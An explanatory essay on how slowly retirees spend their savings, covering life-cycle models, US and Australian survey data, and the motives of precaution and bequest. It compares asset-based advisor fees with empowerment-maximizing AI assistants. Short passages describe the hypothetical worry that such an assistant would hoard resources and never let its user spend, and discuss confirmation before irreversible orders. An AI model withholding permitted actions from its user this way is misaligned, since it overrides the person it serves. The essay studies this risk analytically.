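# Retirement underspending and asset-based financial advice as a precedent for accumulation bias

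## What is the claim, and what must a reader know first?

Retirement underspending means spending less in retirement than a person would choose on reflection, given the risks they face and what they want their money to do. In asset-based financial advice, the client pays the advisor a yearly percentage of the money the advisor manages. A retiree who hires such an advisor relies partly on withdrawals from the account to support her standard of living, but those withdrawals reduce the advisor's fees. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear a similar arrangement in AI assistants whose purpose is to keep a person's options as wide as possible. The retiree's arrangement with her advisor may be a precedent, with the advantage that economists can observe what retirees hold and what advisors charge.

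### A retiree with a million dollars

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has $1,000,000 in an investment account. Her pension and Social Security (the US public old-age benefit) pay her $40,000 a year, which covers her bills. Her advisor charges 1% of the balance each year, initially $10,000. How much of the million should she spend, and how fast?

Economists usually begin with the life-cycle model, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg proposed in 1954. In this model, people save while they work and spend the savings in retirement to keep their standard of living steady. Drawing down savings in retirement is called decumulation. *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (French, Jones and McGee, 2023) describes the simplest version of the model, which has no bequest motive (the wish to leave wealth to others at death) and no uncertainty about how long anyone will live.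 This version predicts that households start decumulating as soon as they retire and die with nothing.

To see why, suppose the woman knows that she will die on her 90th birthday, doesn't plan to leave money to anyone, faces no surprise bills, and earns just enough on her savings, after the fee, to keep up with inflation. Her million dollars has to last twenty years, so her best plan is to spend $50,000 a year on top of her pension. She will have spent half the money by the time she is 80 and all of it by 90.

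The even split follows from the assumption that each extra dollar spent in a year adds less enjoyment than the one before. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time*, a paper on what it would take for such models to give usable advice, includes the standard formula, u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). Here c is a year's spending, u is the satisfaction it brings, and ρ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as spending rises. When ρ is 2, the formula becomes −1/c. Suppose she has $100,000 of savings to use over two years, with spending measured in thousands of dollars. If she uses it all in one year, she spends $140,000 that year and $40,000 in the other, and her total satisfaction is about −0.032. If she splits it evenly, she spends $90,000 each year and the total is higher, at about −0.022. The same comparison works for any two years of her retirement, so she spends the same amount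 every year.

Any money she doesn't spend in a given year carries over, with any interest, and adds to the next year's pension. Money left over in her last year can't be spent later, and the model includes only her own satisfaction, so she should leave none. Fuller versions weight each future year by the chance of living to see it and let investment returns vary, but *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* reports that under most standard academic models, retirees should still deliberately use up all or nearly all of their savings and then live from one pension payment to the next.

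Retirees have reasons for holding money that the simplest version leaves out. They may want to leave some to their children, or keep it in case they live a long time, have medical bills or face other risks, which economists call precautionary saving. French, Jones and McGee add that many older people enjoy living in their homes, find it costly to move, and have few good ways to spend the home's value while they live there. Drawing down savings slowly therefore does not prove that a retiree is underspending. A woman who keeps $400,000 for nursing care or for her daughter may be spending exactly what she would choose after careful thought.

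She also does not know when she will die, which is the practical problem with dividing by twenty. She could instead buy an annuity, a contract that turns a lump sum into income for life. An insurer can offer this because buyers who die early leave money in the pool for buyers who live long. Her pension and Social Security already work in roughly this way, and French, Jones and McGee point out that such wealth falls to zero at death and cannot go to heirs. In principle, an annuity protects her against outliving her money better than savings do, but she gives up the lump sum and can no longer spend it on a new roof or leave it to anyone.

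Another way is the 4% rule, a rule of thumb among financial planners. She withdraws 4% of her savings in the first year, $40,000, and raises that sum with inflation each year, so after a year of 3% inflation she takes $41,200. The starting rate is low to leave a margin for bad markets and a longer than average life, so if neither comes, money remains. On the earlier assumption that her savings only keep pace with inflation, she would reach 90 with $200,000 in today's money still in the account, and nothing in the rule covers what she might like to do with it.

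### How the advisor earns a living

The woman's arrangement with her advisor is ordinary. The asset-based fee, also called an AUM (assets under management) fee, is the most common way of paying investment advisors, according to *Subscription-based Advisory Fees*, a staff bulletin from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The bulletin lists typical yearly rates of 0.25%, 1% or 2%, and clients commonly pay at the end of each quarter. Kiplinger's *Should I Pay a Financial Adviser an Assets Under Management Fee?* puts the average near 1%, with lower rates of around 0.75% to 0.9% for portfolios above $1 million. Her $10,000 fee is therefore close to average, though perhaps a little high for an account of her size.

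The other common method is the commission, a one-time payment that the advisor receives for selling a product. (Some advisors charge by the hour, a flat sum, or a monthly subscription.) In a sample client summary that the agency never adopted, SEC staff wrote that a broker who earns more with every trade has an incentive to encourage frequent trading. A fee on assets removes that incentive, because the advisor earns the same however often the client trades. But the firm collects more in fees when the account holds more assets, so it may have an incentive to encourage the client to add to them, according to suggested wording for client disclosures quoted by COMPLY, a vendor of compliance services.

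If an advisor acted on that incentive by discouraging withdrawals, that would be accumulation bias. The term means a helper's tendency to favour holding resources over using them because the helper's measure of success includes what the person holds but not what the person enjoys. Advice is biased in this sense only if it would have been different under a measure that did not rise with the balance. An advisor who urges the woman to keep $300,000 in reserve because her mother lived to 101 and spent six years in a nursing home is giving sensible advice, even though it also protects the fee. The term does not imply greed, since an advisor may sincerely want the best for a client, see each quarter that the account has grown, and conclude that things are going well.

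### Why anyone would compare this with an AI assistant

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that tries to keep as many outcomes as possible within a person's reach, instead of guessing what the person wants and delivering it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person choose where to walk. Their assistant moves the objects, because it is scored on empowerment, a formal measure of how many different outcomes a person's actions can bring about. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds on the same idea, which is appealing because an assistant that never guesses a person's goal can't guess it wrong. But the measure is awkward to apply to money. The essay *Empowerment is (almost)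 All We Need*, which argues that safe AI need only empower people, quotes the researchers who introduced the measure in 2005: "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options." Someone with a million dollars could buy a house by the sea, travel for years, or pay for a grandchild's education. Once they spend the money on travel, they can't use it to buy the house. An assistant that scores only what remains possible would therefore count the trip as a loss and ignore the person's enjoyment of it. Critics have worried that such an assistant, if it looked far enough ahead, would never let its user spend.

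### Four claims that can fail separately

The resemblance between the advisor and the assistant is suggestive, but an argument from precedent needs more than a resemblance. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. Many retirees spend less than they would choose on reflection.
2. An asset-based fee rewards the advisor for money that stays in the account.
3. Advisors respond to that reward, so that their clients spend less than the same people would under another form of pay.
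4. An AI assistant that maximizes empowerment would be in the advisor's position.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. An AI assistant might also hoard on its user's behalf even if every human advisor behaved impeccably, though the history of human advice would then offer no precedent for it.

A researcher can't tell from retirees' balances alone whether they spend too little. Suppose the woman dies at 90 and leaves $900,000. She may have meant it for a niece, or kept it in case she needed a decade of dementia care. Or she may have wanted for years to see Japan and never felt she could afford it. Her bank statements would look the same in each case, but only in the last did she underspend. The motive also matters for policy. French, Jones and McGee argue that if people hold on to wealth mainly as a precaution, low demand for annuities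 and long-term care insurance may be a sign that those markets are failing, and a government might have reason to intervene. If people save mostly for heirs or to keep their homes, these products may be worth little to them and intervention may do little good.

Whether the fee rewards holding depends on both the contract and how clients respond to their advisor. Under the contract, if the woman withdraws $50,000, the next year's fee is $500 lower than it would have been. But a client who feels that she has to plead for her own money can move the account to a competitor, and then the advisor loses the whole fee rather than a twentieth of it. Retirees could be underspending badly out of habit or fear even if the fee, on balance, gave advisors little reason to encourage it.

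Advisors may not act on this incentive. US investment advisors owe their clients a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the client's interest, and many may honour it. Client preferences also make the evidence harder to interpret. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* repeats an industry remark that a good way for an advisor to get fired is to recommend running wealth down to zero. This is hearsay, but if it is right, advisors paid by the hour would also tell clients to spend cautiously, so the same advice from an advisor who charges on assets would not be evidence of bias. The useful comparison is between the advice similar clients get from advisors paid in different ways, or between the advice the same advisors give before and after the way they are paid changes.

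Finally, even if advisors do hold their clients back, it would not follow that an AI assistant would. An advisor has an income at stake, whereas an assistant has an objective that its designers can write in more than one way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures the influence a person has given how they actually behave, while much earlier work measured the most influence the person could have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the original measure has no clear connection to a person's ability to attain goals, and they propose one that counts attainable goals and allows for human error. By their analysis, an assistant with this objective would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, partly because the order might be a mistake and partly because waiting leaves the person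 with the choice for longer. It would still obey in the end, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain the goals behind them. Spending is mostly irreversible, so this reasoning applies fairly directly to a retiree who asks for $50,000 of her own money. However, it rests on small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham leave the tests to later work.

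## How slowly do retirees spend their savings?

The first of the four claims is that many retirees spend less than they would choose on reflection. Savings balances are relevant evidence, though not proof, because there would be little underspending to explain if retirees spent their savings as fast as the life-cycle model predicts. Most of the American evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed people over 50 every two years since 1992. Newer figures suggest that retirees draw on their savings more than earlier accounts implied. For some years, the usual summary of the evidence was that retirees, especially rich ones, hardly touch their savings.

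### What is left after twenty years

The longest recent follow-up is *Asset Decumulation Over Retirement and the Role of Guaranteed Income Streams* (2026), from the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), a nonprofit research group. It uses survey waves from 1992 to 2022 to compare households' assets one or two years after retirement with their assets 21 or 22 years after. It counts all assets except the home, minus debts. According to BenefitsPRO's *Guaranteed income streams can help retirees preserve assets* (2026), EBRI sorted the households into a low group (less than $200,000), a middle group ($200,000 to $499,000), and a high group ($500,000 or more), all in 2022 dollars.

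EBRI had published a similar study eight years earlier, using survey waves up to 2014. That study, *Asset Decumulation or Asset Preservation?* (Banerjee 2018), found that the richest retirees had drawn down the least. Their median assets fell by just under 11%, from $857,450 just after retirement to $763,900 eighteen years later, according to PLANADVISER's *Why Are Retirees Spending Down So Slowly?*

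| Assets at retirement | Fall in median after 18 years (2018 study) | Fall in median after 21–22 years (2026 study) | Households with all they started with, or more (2026) | Households with less than half left (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24% | 43% | 33% | 54% |
| Middle | 27% | 30% | 43% | 40% |
| High | 11% | 42% | 31% | 43% |

A household that spread its savings evenly over a thirty-year retirement, with returns that only matched inflation, would have used 60% of them by year 18 and about 72% by year 21 or 22. The high group drew down its savings at less than a fifth of that pace in the 2018 study and at nearly three-fifths of it in the 2026 study.

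The medians hide a very wide spread. Suppose five households retire with $300,000 each, and two decades later they have nothing, $60,000, $210,000, $330,000 and $600,000. The median has fallen by 30%, but only one household is near it. Two have used up most or all of their money, and two have more than they started with. EBRI's middle group looks much like this. In all three groups, only 9% to 15% of households ended with between half and four-fifths of their starting savings. Most had either used up a great deal or kept nearly everything.

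Any underspending is therefore likely to be found mainly among the households that kept everything. In its press release, EBRI (2026) puts these at about a third of retirees by their mid-80s, and adds that high or rising balances may be a concern if they reflect "unnecessary underspending". The low group has much less room for it. Its median was only $34,089 soon after retirement, and EBRI states that over half of the group ended with about $17,000 or less. (That is hard to square with a 43% fall in the median, which would leave about $19,400, but the sum is small either way.)

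### Why the richest group's figure moved so far

EBRI's longer follow-up can't explain most of the change. EBRI wanted the later waves partly because people in their mid-80s are more likely to lose a spouse or pay for care at the end of life. PLANADVISER's *DB Income Linked to Slower Drawdowns for Low-, Middle-Asset Retirees* splits the 2026 results by whether the household had a defined benefit pension, in which an employer pays a set income for life. By 17 or 18 years after retirement, assets in the high group were down 32% among households with such a pension and 25% among those without, compared with 11% at the same point in the 2018 study. By 21 or 22 years, the households with pensions were down 47%, while those without were down only 10%. If late-life costs were draining rich households in general, both declines should have grown.

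The group boundaries also fell in real terms. EBRI used the same dollar cutoffs in both studies, but the first was in 2015 dollars and the second in 2022 dollars, and prices rose by nearly a quarter in between. A household with $500,000 in the new study had about $405,000 in 2015 dollars, which would have put it in the old study's middle group. The new high group therefore includes some less wealthy households. This could have made the high group's decline somewhat larger, but the middle group's median fell by only 27% in the 2018 study, so adding some of its members could hardly produce falls of 25% to 32% by itself.

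The last factor, and probably the most important, is that balances change with market returns as well as withdrawals. Suppose a woman retires with $500,000 and withdraws $25,000 at the end of each year. If her investments earn 5% a year above inflation, the returns replace every withdrawal, and she still has $500,000 after ten years. If they earn nothing, she has $250,000 left. Her withdrawals are identical, but a researcher who saw only the balances would think she had spent nothing in the first case and half her savings in the second. The researcher could also overestimate spending, since a retiree who withdraws nothing in a year when her investments fall by 20% appears to have spent a fifth of her money. To avoid these errors, some researchers, including David Blanchett and Michael Finke, estimate withdrawal rates instead.

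The survey dates fit this explanation. Anyone who was 18 years into retirement by 2014 had retired by 1996, in time for the stock boom of the late 1990s. By 2022, the survey could include people at the same stage who had retired as late as 2004. Many of them had missed some or all of the boom and then lived through the 2008 crash. The richest households own most of the shares, so their figure should move most with the markets, while the middle group's figure hardly changed between the studies. The low group owns few shares, so late-life costs are a more plausible reason for its larger fall.

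The way the first study counted assets may also have made the earlier retirees look more frugal than they were. EBRI (2018) explains in a footnote to its press release that the study left out money in a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, until the owner moved it to an individual retirement account (IRA). For example, if a retiree had $100,000 in an IRA and $300,000 in a 401(k), spent $40,000 from the 401(k) and then moved the rest to the IRA, her measured assets would rise from $100,000 to $360,000, even though she had spent a tenth of her savings.

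The claim that retirees hardly spend their savings therefore no longer describes the typical rich household over two decades, though it does describe a large minority at every level of wealth. Good markets don't fully explain the earlier figure either. In the life-cycle model, a retiree whose investments do unexpectedly well should spend more, so leaving the gains in the account also counts as slow spending.

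A fall of 42% may still be slow for someone in her mid-80s, because she has fewer years left to pay for. Suppose a man has $600,000 at 65 and expects to live another twenty years, which gives him $30,000 for each. If he has $400,000 at 80 and expects to live ten more, he has $40,000 for each, a third more than before, even though his wealth has fallen by a third. In *Inequality in Comprehensive Wealth*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Landel, Love and Smith (2026) applied this reasoning to the same survey. They added up each household's resources, including its home, Social Security and any pension, and calculated the yearly income that the total would buy as a fairly priced annuity. The median rises throughout retirement, so the typical household is spending its resources more slowly than its life expectancy is shrinking. College-educated and White households account for the rise, while the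 figure stays flat or falls slightly for other groups. Landel and colleagues point out that a life-cycle model with bequests and medical costs can produce the same rise, so it isn't evidence of a mistake.

### The first twelve years after 65

*Asset decumulation in retirement* (Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch, 2025) used the same survey to follow people who turned 65 between 1995 and 2008 for twelve years each. The research institute of TIAA, a large American provider of retirement plans and annuities, published it. Excluding the home, the median person still had about 68% of their age-65 wealth after twelve years, and nearly 40% of people had more than they started with. (The institute's web summary gives the age for both figures as 72, but twelve years after 65 is 77.) Including the home, the median person had kept nearly 85%.

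The even thirty-year plan would leave 60% at that point, so the median person is only a little behind it. Here too, the people who hold more than they started with are more striking. The richest quarter kept 71% at the median, the next quarter 67% and the one below that 55%. Averages show much steeper declines of 54%, 76% and 95%, because Bavafa and colleagues calculated them on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives heavy weight to households that lose nearly everything.

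This sample included only people who survived all twelve years. Without some such rule, deaths can badly distort comparisons over time, because richer people tend to live longer. For example, if four 65-year-olds have $800,000 each and six have $200,000 each, their average is $440,000 and their median is $200,000. Over the next fifteen years, each spends a quarter of their savings, and one of the richer people and four of the poorer ones die. The five survivors have an average of $420,000, less than 5% below the original figure, and their median is $600,000, three times the original. Comparing survivors with their own earlier balances avoids this distortion, but the results then describe only people who lived to at least 77. They leave out those who died at 70, who may have had an expensive illness or left their savings untouched. Banerjee followed people for up to twenty years or until they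 died, so his later medians also come from survivors. Sorting people by wealth reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because a group with $500,000 or more also includes multimillionaires.

How fast people draw down their savings depends a good deal on the type of account. By year twelve, the median holder had drawn down about 85% of their directly held stocks and funds, about half of their IRA, and only a quarter of their checking and savings accounts. The steep fall in stocks comes largely from people with moderate wealth and small holdings. In a shorter version of the paper, Bavafa and colleagues report that the richest quarter kept nearly half of theirs. Advisors would normally charge asset-based fees on stocks and IRAs, so the typical retiree draws first on the assets that generate those fees. The richest retirees, whose holdings could generate the largest fees, draw on these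 assets more slowly.

IRA balances decline steadily partly because the law requires older owners to withdraw a share each year, known as the required minimum distribution. But they don't have to spend what they withdraw. If a woman takes a required $20,000 out of her IRA and puts it in a savings account, her total savings fall only by the tax on the withdrawal.

Bavafa and colleagues also found that people who understand money better draw it down more slowly. They counted people as financially literate if they correctly answered three standard questions, on compound interest, inflation and spreading risk. The median wealth of this group fell by 23% over the twelve years, against 45% for everyone else. Financially literate people started out richer, but they were still more likely to keep or increase their wealth than others in the same quarter of the wealth distribution. If people spent slowly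 mainly because they didn't understand money, one would expect the opposite. But financially literate people may also expect longer lives, earn better returns, or have stronger saving habits, so the comparison can't establish that they are choosing well. Bavafa and colleagues suggest that better financial education might help older people hold on to more wealth, and they treat this as a benefit, though whether it is one depends on what those people wanted the money for.

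### Pensions and later generations

Retirees with a steady income tend to leave their savings alone. In Banerjee's study, the median assets of people with pensions fell by only 4% in eighteen years, compared with 34% for people without pensions. He also found that the median household spent roughly its income at every age, which would explain why people with more regular income had less need to touch their savings. In EBRI's newer study, households in the low group without a pension had lost 89% of their assets after 21 or 22 years, compared with 29% for those with one. In the middle group, the figures were 57% and 18%. The pattern reversed only in the high group.

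The life-cycle model doesn't obviously predict that retirees with pensions spend their savings more slowly. *Can the Drawdown Patterns of Earlier Cohorts Help Predict Boomers’ Behavior?* (Siliciano and Wettstein 2021), a Boston College working paper, explains why with a two-period model of early and late retirement. A retiree has savings *a*, receives a pension *b* in each period, and draws an amount *d* from her savings in the first. If she is certain to live through both periods and doesn't want to leave money behind, she draws half her savings in the first period (*d/a* = 1/2), whatever the size of her pension.

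Now suppose she reaches the second period only with probability *p*. Her best choice becomes *d/a* = 1/(1+*p*) + [(1−*p*)/(1+*p*)] × (*b/a*). She now draws down her savings faster if her pension is larger, because the pension will support her if she survives. With even odds of survival, she draws 70% of her savings in the first period if her pension is a tenth of their size, and 83% if it is half their size.

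If instead she is certain to survive but wants a fixed sum *B* left at the end, for heirs or medical bills, then *d/a* = 1/2 − *B*/(2*a*). With savings of $400,000 and a reserve of $100,000, she draws 37.5% in the first period. If she had a pension in place of half those savings, the same reserve would take up a larger share of her $200,000, and she would draw only 25%. So the effect of a pension on drawdown depends on why people hold on to money.

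In the survey data, households with pensions drew down their savings more slowly. Siliciano and Wettstein compared 3,425 households at retirement and at age 70, controlling for education, housing and other characteristics. They estimated that a household that retired with $200,000 and a pension had about $28,000 more left at 70 than a similar household without a pension. The gap was larger at 75. At 80 it was proportionally about as large, but only 647 households remained in the comparison and the result was not statistically significant. People with pensions may differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as how cautious they are, so the pension may not be the cause.

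If pensions are the reason retirees spend slowly, later generations should draw down their savings faster, because fewer of them will have pensions. In the Boston College sample, 73% of households had a defined benefit pension. By March 2025, only 14% of private-industry workers in the United States had access to one, according to official figures quoted in the Miami Herald's *EBRI traced 89% of retirement savings loss to one gap* (2026). Siliciano and Wettstein estimate that households without pensions would use up 24% of their wealth by age 70 and run out at about 85. They seem to have made an error converting from logarithms. The 24% should be about 19%, which would make the money last longer.

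The evidence on younger retirees is mixed. Among the 240 early Baby Boomer households in the Boston College data, those with pensions did not draw down their savings more slowly than those without. In the TIAA study, people who turned 65 between 2002 and 2008 drew down faster at first than those who turned 65 between 1995 and 2000, but by year twelve the two groups had kept about the same share. The 2008 crash could explain some of the early difference. Landel and colleagues find that resources per expected year of life rise with age in both younger and older generations. It is reasonable to forecast that younger retirees will draw down faster, but they have not been retired for long.

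### Australia

Australian retirees also spend their savings slowly. Employers in Australia must pay into a private retirement account for each worker, known as superannuation or super. nestegg's *‘Most retirees die with the bulk of their wealth intact’* (2020) takes its headline from the conclusion of the Retirement Income Review, a government inquiry that examined how retirees use these accounts. The review's evidence included data from one large fund, where members who died left 90% of the balance they had at retirement, according to Morningstar's *Five ways the Retirement Review points to new policies*.

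The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, has since reported survey evidence in Investment Magazine (2026) that the average super balances of Australians aged 60 to 64 in 2003–04 rose 37% after inflation by the time they were 76 to 80. Their average financial wealth outside the home grew by 14%. The institute's *Simpler Super Briefing Deck* (2025) projects that if retirees keep drawing down at this rate, bequests will make up $1 in every $3 paid out of super by 2059, up from $1 in $5 today.

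These figures may be distorted in the same ways as the American ones. Grattan's averages for ages 76 to 80 include only people who lived that long, and some of the people in their early 60s were probably still working and paying in. The fund's figure also leaves out people who emptied their accounts before they died, because they were no longer members. Suppose ten people retire with $200,000 each, six spend everything and close their accounts, and four die with $180,000 each. The fund would find that members who died had left 90% of their balance, although the ten together left only 36%.

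This may explain how the Review's evidence can be consistent with a claim by the Association of Superannuation Funds of Australia, an industry body, that the vast majority of retirees have no super left when they die. Magzter's *In Search Of Certainty* reports that the association based this claim on tax and regulatory data. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't contradict the Review's claim about total wealth. Super made up only a small part of what older households owned, and the family home was the main asset for most of them, according to the Australian Government's *Retirement Income Review Final Report* (2021). About 71% of people aged 65 and over also received the Age Pension or another pension payment in 2019. An Australian could therefore spend all her super, live on the Age Pension, and still die with most of her wealth intact in her house.

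## How much of the slow spending do good reasons explain?

Someone who dies with most of her wealth in her house or retirement account may have had good reasons to keep it. French, Jones and McGee review the three main ones: precaution, bequests and attachment to the home. Models built from these motives can reproduce the slow decline in retirees' savings quite closely. But very different mixtures of the motives fit about equally well, which makes the close fit weaker evidence that they explain the slow spending.

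### Long lives and medical bills

How long savings must last depends partly on health and income. According to one estimate in the review, an unhealthy 70-year-old man with a low income can expect to live about six more years, while a healthy woman of the same age with a high income can expect sixteen and has a good chance of living longer than that. Richer retirees have more years to pay for on average, so they have more reason to spend slowly.

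Medical costs also rise with age. Among single retirees in the middle third by income, average medical spending rises from about $6,000 a year at 76 to $26,000 at 100, in 2014 dollars. These figures include payments by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. Nearly all older Americans have Medicare, but it covers only the first 20 days of a nursing home stay and part of the next 80. Medicaid may pay for a longer stay, but only after a retiree has spent most of her savings. A retiree with substantial savings therefore has more to lose from bad health than one with none.

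The bills fall very unevenly. In any year, 5% of older people account for about half of all out-of-pocket spending by their age group. Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) cites an estimate that 43% of baby boomers will have long-term care costs, averaging $242,373. An insurance pool could in principle cover each member for about $104,000 (43% of that average) plus running costs. Someone who relies on savings instead needs at least $242,000 to be ready for an average case, and has a 57% chance of never needing it for care. As a group, careful people who save this way would therefore leave a lot of money when they die even if they had no wish to, and economists call these accidental bequests.

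### Heirs and houses

French, Jones and McGee report that 41% of households in their sample left no bequest, while the rest left an average of $335,000 and the largest 5% of estates exceeded $1 million. Bequests would follow this pattern if they were a luxury that people care about only once they have enough for themselves. But accidental bequests could also produce it, because poorer people can rely on Medicaid and have less reason to save, while richer people save for a nursing home and often don't need one.

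The clearest evidence that people intend some bequests comes from couples. In 31% of couples, some wealth goes to someone other than the survivor when the first spouse dies, and the average amount is $248,000. The survivor could have received this money, so these bequests are probably intentional.

A home is harder to spend than a bank account. Retirees hold on average 46% of their wealth in housing, and homeowners hold 69%. Suppose a widow owns a house worth $400,000. If she sells it, she pays an agent 5% to 6%, or $20,000 to $24,000, and may owe capital gains tax that her heirs could often avoid by inheriting the house. She also has to pay rent somewhere else. Medicaid often excludes the value of a home when determining eligibility but counts cash, so she could lose coverage until she has spent most of the proceeds.

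She could instead take out a reverse mortgage, which would pay her an income while she lives in the house and be repaid when the house is sold. Only 2.1% of homeowners aged 65 or over had one in 2011. The loans are expensive and hard to understand, and some owners may want to keep the house for their heirs or as a reserve.

Housing explains much less of the slow spending of money that advisors manage. Advisors don't usually charge a yearly fee on a client's house, and the difficulty of selling the house gives the client no obvious reason to leave her investments unspent. If anything, she should be more willing to spend them because she could sell the house in an emergency.

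### Why balances cannot reveal the motive

Suppose an 85-year-old woman has $300,000 and plans for two more periods of life, each lasting a few years. She fears a $100,000 nursing home bill at the end, so she sets that amount aside and spends $100,000 in each period. Her neighbour also has $300,000. She isn't worried about nursing homes but wants to leave her son $100,000, so she also spends $100,000 in each period. Halfway through, both women have $200,000, and if the bill never comes, both leave $100,000 when they die. A researcher couldn't tell from their spending, their savings or even their wills which woman was saving for care and which was saving for her son.

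Economists face the same problem when they fit life-cycle models to survey data. They can measure things such as death rates and medical costs at each age, but not how much people dislike risk, how patient they are, or how much they care about their heirs. So they try different values for these preferences. For each set of values, a computer works out the best spending plan and simulates the savings of thousands of retirees who follow it. The economists keep the values that bring the simulated savings closest to those in the survey.

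In 2010, Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Bailey Jones modelled retirees' wealth without a bequest motive. Their model matched median wealth by age, income and generation, and even produced a realistic spread of accidental bequests. When they allowed for a bequest motive, they estimated a strong one, especially among the richest, while their other estimates changed only modestly. The two versions fit the data almost equally well. French, Jones and McGee call this the fundamental identification problem in the field, meaning that the data cannot single out one explanation. Comparing rich and poor retirees doesn't solve it, because all three motives are strongest among the rich.

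These models also assume that retirees carry out the best plan for their own preferences. Suppose a third woman with $300,000 wants to spend more but can't bring herself to. If she too has $200,000 left halfway through retirement, the procedure will attribute her caution to a fear of medical bills or a wish to leave money to her heirs, because the model includes no other explanation. A good fit shows that good reasons could produce the balances, but it is not evidence that underspending is rare.

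### Evidence beyond balances

Offering the two neighbours insurance is one way to tell them apart. If the chance of the $100,000 bill is one in four, an insurer could cover it for about $25,000. The worried woman should accept, since she would then have $275,000 and could raise her spending to $137,500 in each period. Her neighbour has no reason to buy it.

In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari showed that someone whose only risk is an uncertain lifespan, and who doesn't care about leaving money, should put all her wealth into annuities. American households hold very few annuities and little long-term care insurance. If they saved mainly out of fear of a long and expensive old age, they should want much more of both, so some economists take the low demand as evidence of a bequest motive. The popularity of life insurance, which pays only at death, also suggests such a motive.

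However, people can have other reasons to avoid these products:

- **Price.** People who expect to live long are more likely to buy annuities, which pushes up the price for everyone else. This explains less than one might think, because most standard models still recommend annuities at the prices that result.
- **Access to cash.** A retiree who may need expensive care next year has a reason to keep her lump sum.
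- **Wrong beliefs.** Many people underestimate how long they will live, so an annuity looks like a bad deal to them. By itself, though, this mistake should make them spend their savings faster.
- **Poor coverage.** Care policies usually limit both the number of days and the daily payment. About 23% of 65-year-olds have health conditions that rule them out altogether.
- **Medicaid.** It pays only what other insurers don't, so a private policy partly replaces free coverage. For someone with median wealth, this works like a 65% tax on the policy.

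A retiree may also save both as a precaution and to leave money to her family. $200,000 kept for a nursing home would go to her daughter if she never needed one. An annuity or long-term care insurance would protect her more cheaply but leave less for her daughter. Even a modest wish to leave money could therefore put her off buying either, although she saves mainly as a precaution.

Surveys can ask people to choose between the motives. John Ameriks and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary prize of $100,000 or $250,000 between two locked boxes. Money in one could pay only for the person's own long-term care, and money in the other would go only to heirs. Real savings are harder to interpret because they can serve both purposes. The answers suggested that precaution matters at least as much as bequests for many older people. However, the choices had no real consequences, and people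 may think differently about a prize than about money they have saved for forty years.

Retirees should need smaller reserves in countries where the government pays for more of their care. A study of Sweden and the United States attributes about a third of the difference in how fast retirees draw down wealth to differences in health insurance. This supports the precautionary motive as a partial explanation for slow spending.

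A mistake in the US Social Security formula in the 1970s gave people born between 1911 and 1916 higher benefits than those born just before or after. The group with higher benefits also left significantly larger bequests. Siha Lee and Kegon Tan, who studied the episode, interpret this as a sign that people want to leave money to their heirs. But retirees who kept their spending habits and let the extra income pile up would also have left more, so the larger bequests may not have been intentional.

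The evidence on children also doesn't fit a simple bequest explanation. Survey answers suggest that parents have a stronger wish to leave money than childless people do, but most studies find that parents don't draw down their savings more slowly. Childless people may save more for care because they have no children to look after them, or they may want to leave money to relatives and charities. If neither is true, children may have less influence on retirees' saving than parents believe.

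French, Jones and McGee conclude that precaution and bequests both matter but that their relative importance is unsettled. Studies of insurance purchases tend to find stronger bequest motives, while forced-choice surveys tend to find stronger precaution. The balance probably also differs by income, with precaution dominant in the middle third and bequests more important at the top. This matters for asset-based advice because the clients with the largest accounts are also the most likely to be keeping money for their heirs.

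### Why a careful plan usually leaves a surplus

Even someone who wants to spend everything will probably die with money if she plans for bad luck. Morningstar calculates a safe starting withdrawal by simulating 1,000 possible thirty-year market histories. Using the same pattern of withdrawals as the 4% rule, it finds the highest starting rate at which the money lasts in at least 900 of them. Its 2025 report puts that rate at 3.9%, or $39,000 from $1 million. A simulation counts as a success if any money is left at the end, so the method doesn't penalize a plan for leaving too much.

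In a 2026 column on WTOP, Christine Benz, Morningstar's director of personal finance, writes that if a retiree starts with $1 million in a balanced portfolio and follows this plan, the median balance after thirty years is roughly $2 million. That figure probably isn't adjusted for inflation. If so, at Morningstar's assumed inflation rate of 2.46%, it would buy about what $965,000 buys today, and the typical retiree would finish about as rich as she started.

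If the woman's investments earned a steady return of about 1.1% a year above inflation, withdrawing $39,000 a year would use up the million in thirty years. If they earned a steady 4% above inflation, she would have about $969,000 left in today's money. She could have spent about $55,600 a year instead, but only if she had known in advance that she would earn 4%. Spending $16,600 less each year protects her against bad returns, and if those don't occur, the unspent money remains as a surplus.

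A retiree can't know in advance how much she can safely spend because the possible range is very wide. Morningstar finds that, over thirty-year periods since the late 1920s, someone with half her money in stocks and half in bonds could have started by withdrawing anywhere from 3.9% to 10.5% of her savings a year. The worst time to retire was late 1968 and the best was mid-1982. A retiree who cautiously took 3.9% in 1982 spent little more than a third of what turned out to be possible. Some financial planners argue that a surplus like hers doesn't mean she spent too little, because she needed to be cautious in case markets did badly, just as a homeowner needs fire insurance even if the house never burns down.

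The order of returns also matters. Suppose a woman with $1 million withdraws $40,000 at the start of each year. If her investments halve in the first year and double in the second, she ends with $880,000. If they double first and then halve, she ends with $940,000. Without withdrawals she would have had $1 million either way. Early losses leave her with less because she has to sell investments at low prices, and the money she withdraws can't grow in the recovery. In Morningstar's simulations of an all-stock portfolio, nearly 70% of the retirees who ran out of money had lost money on their investments by the end of the fifth year.

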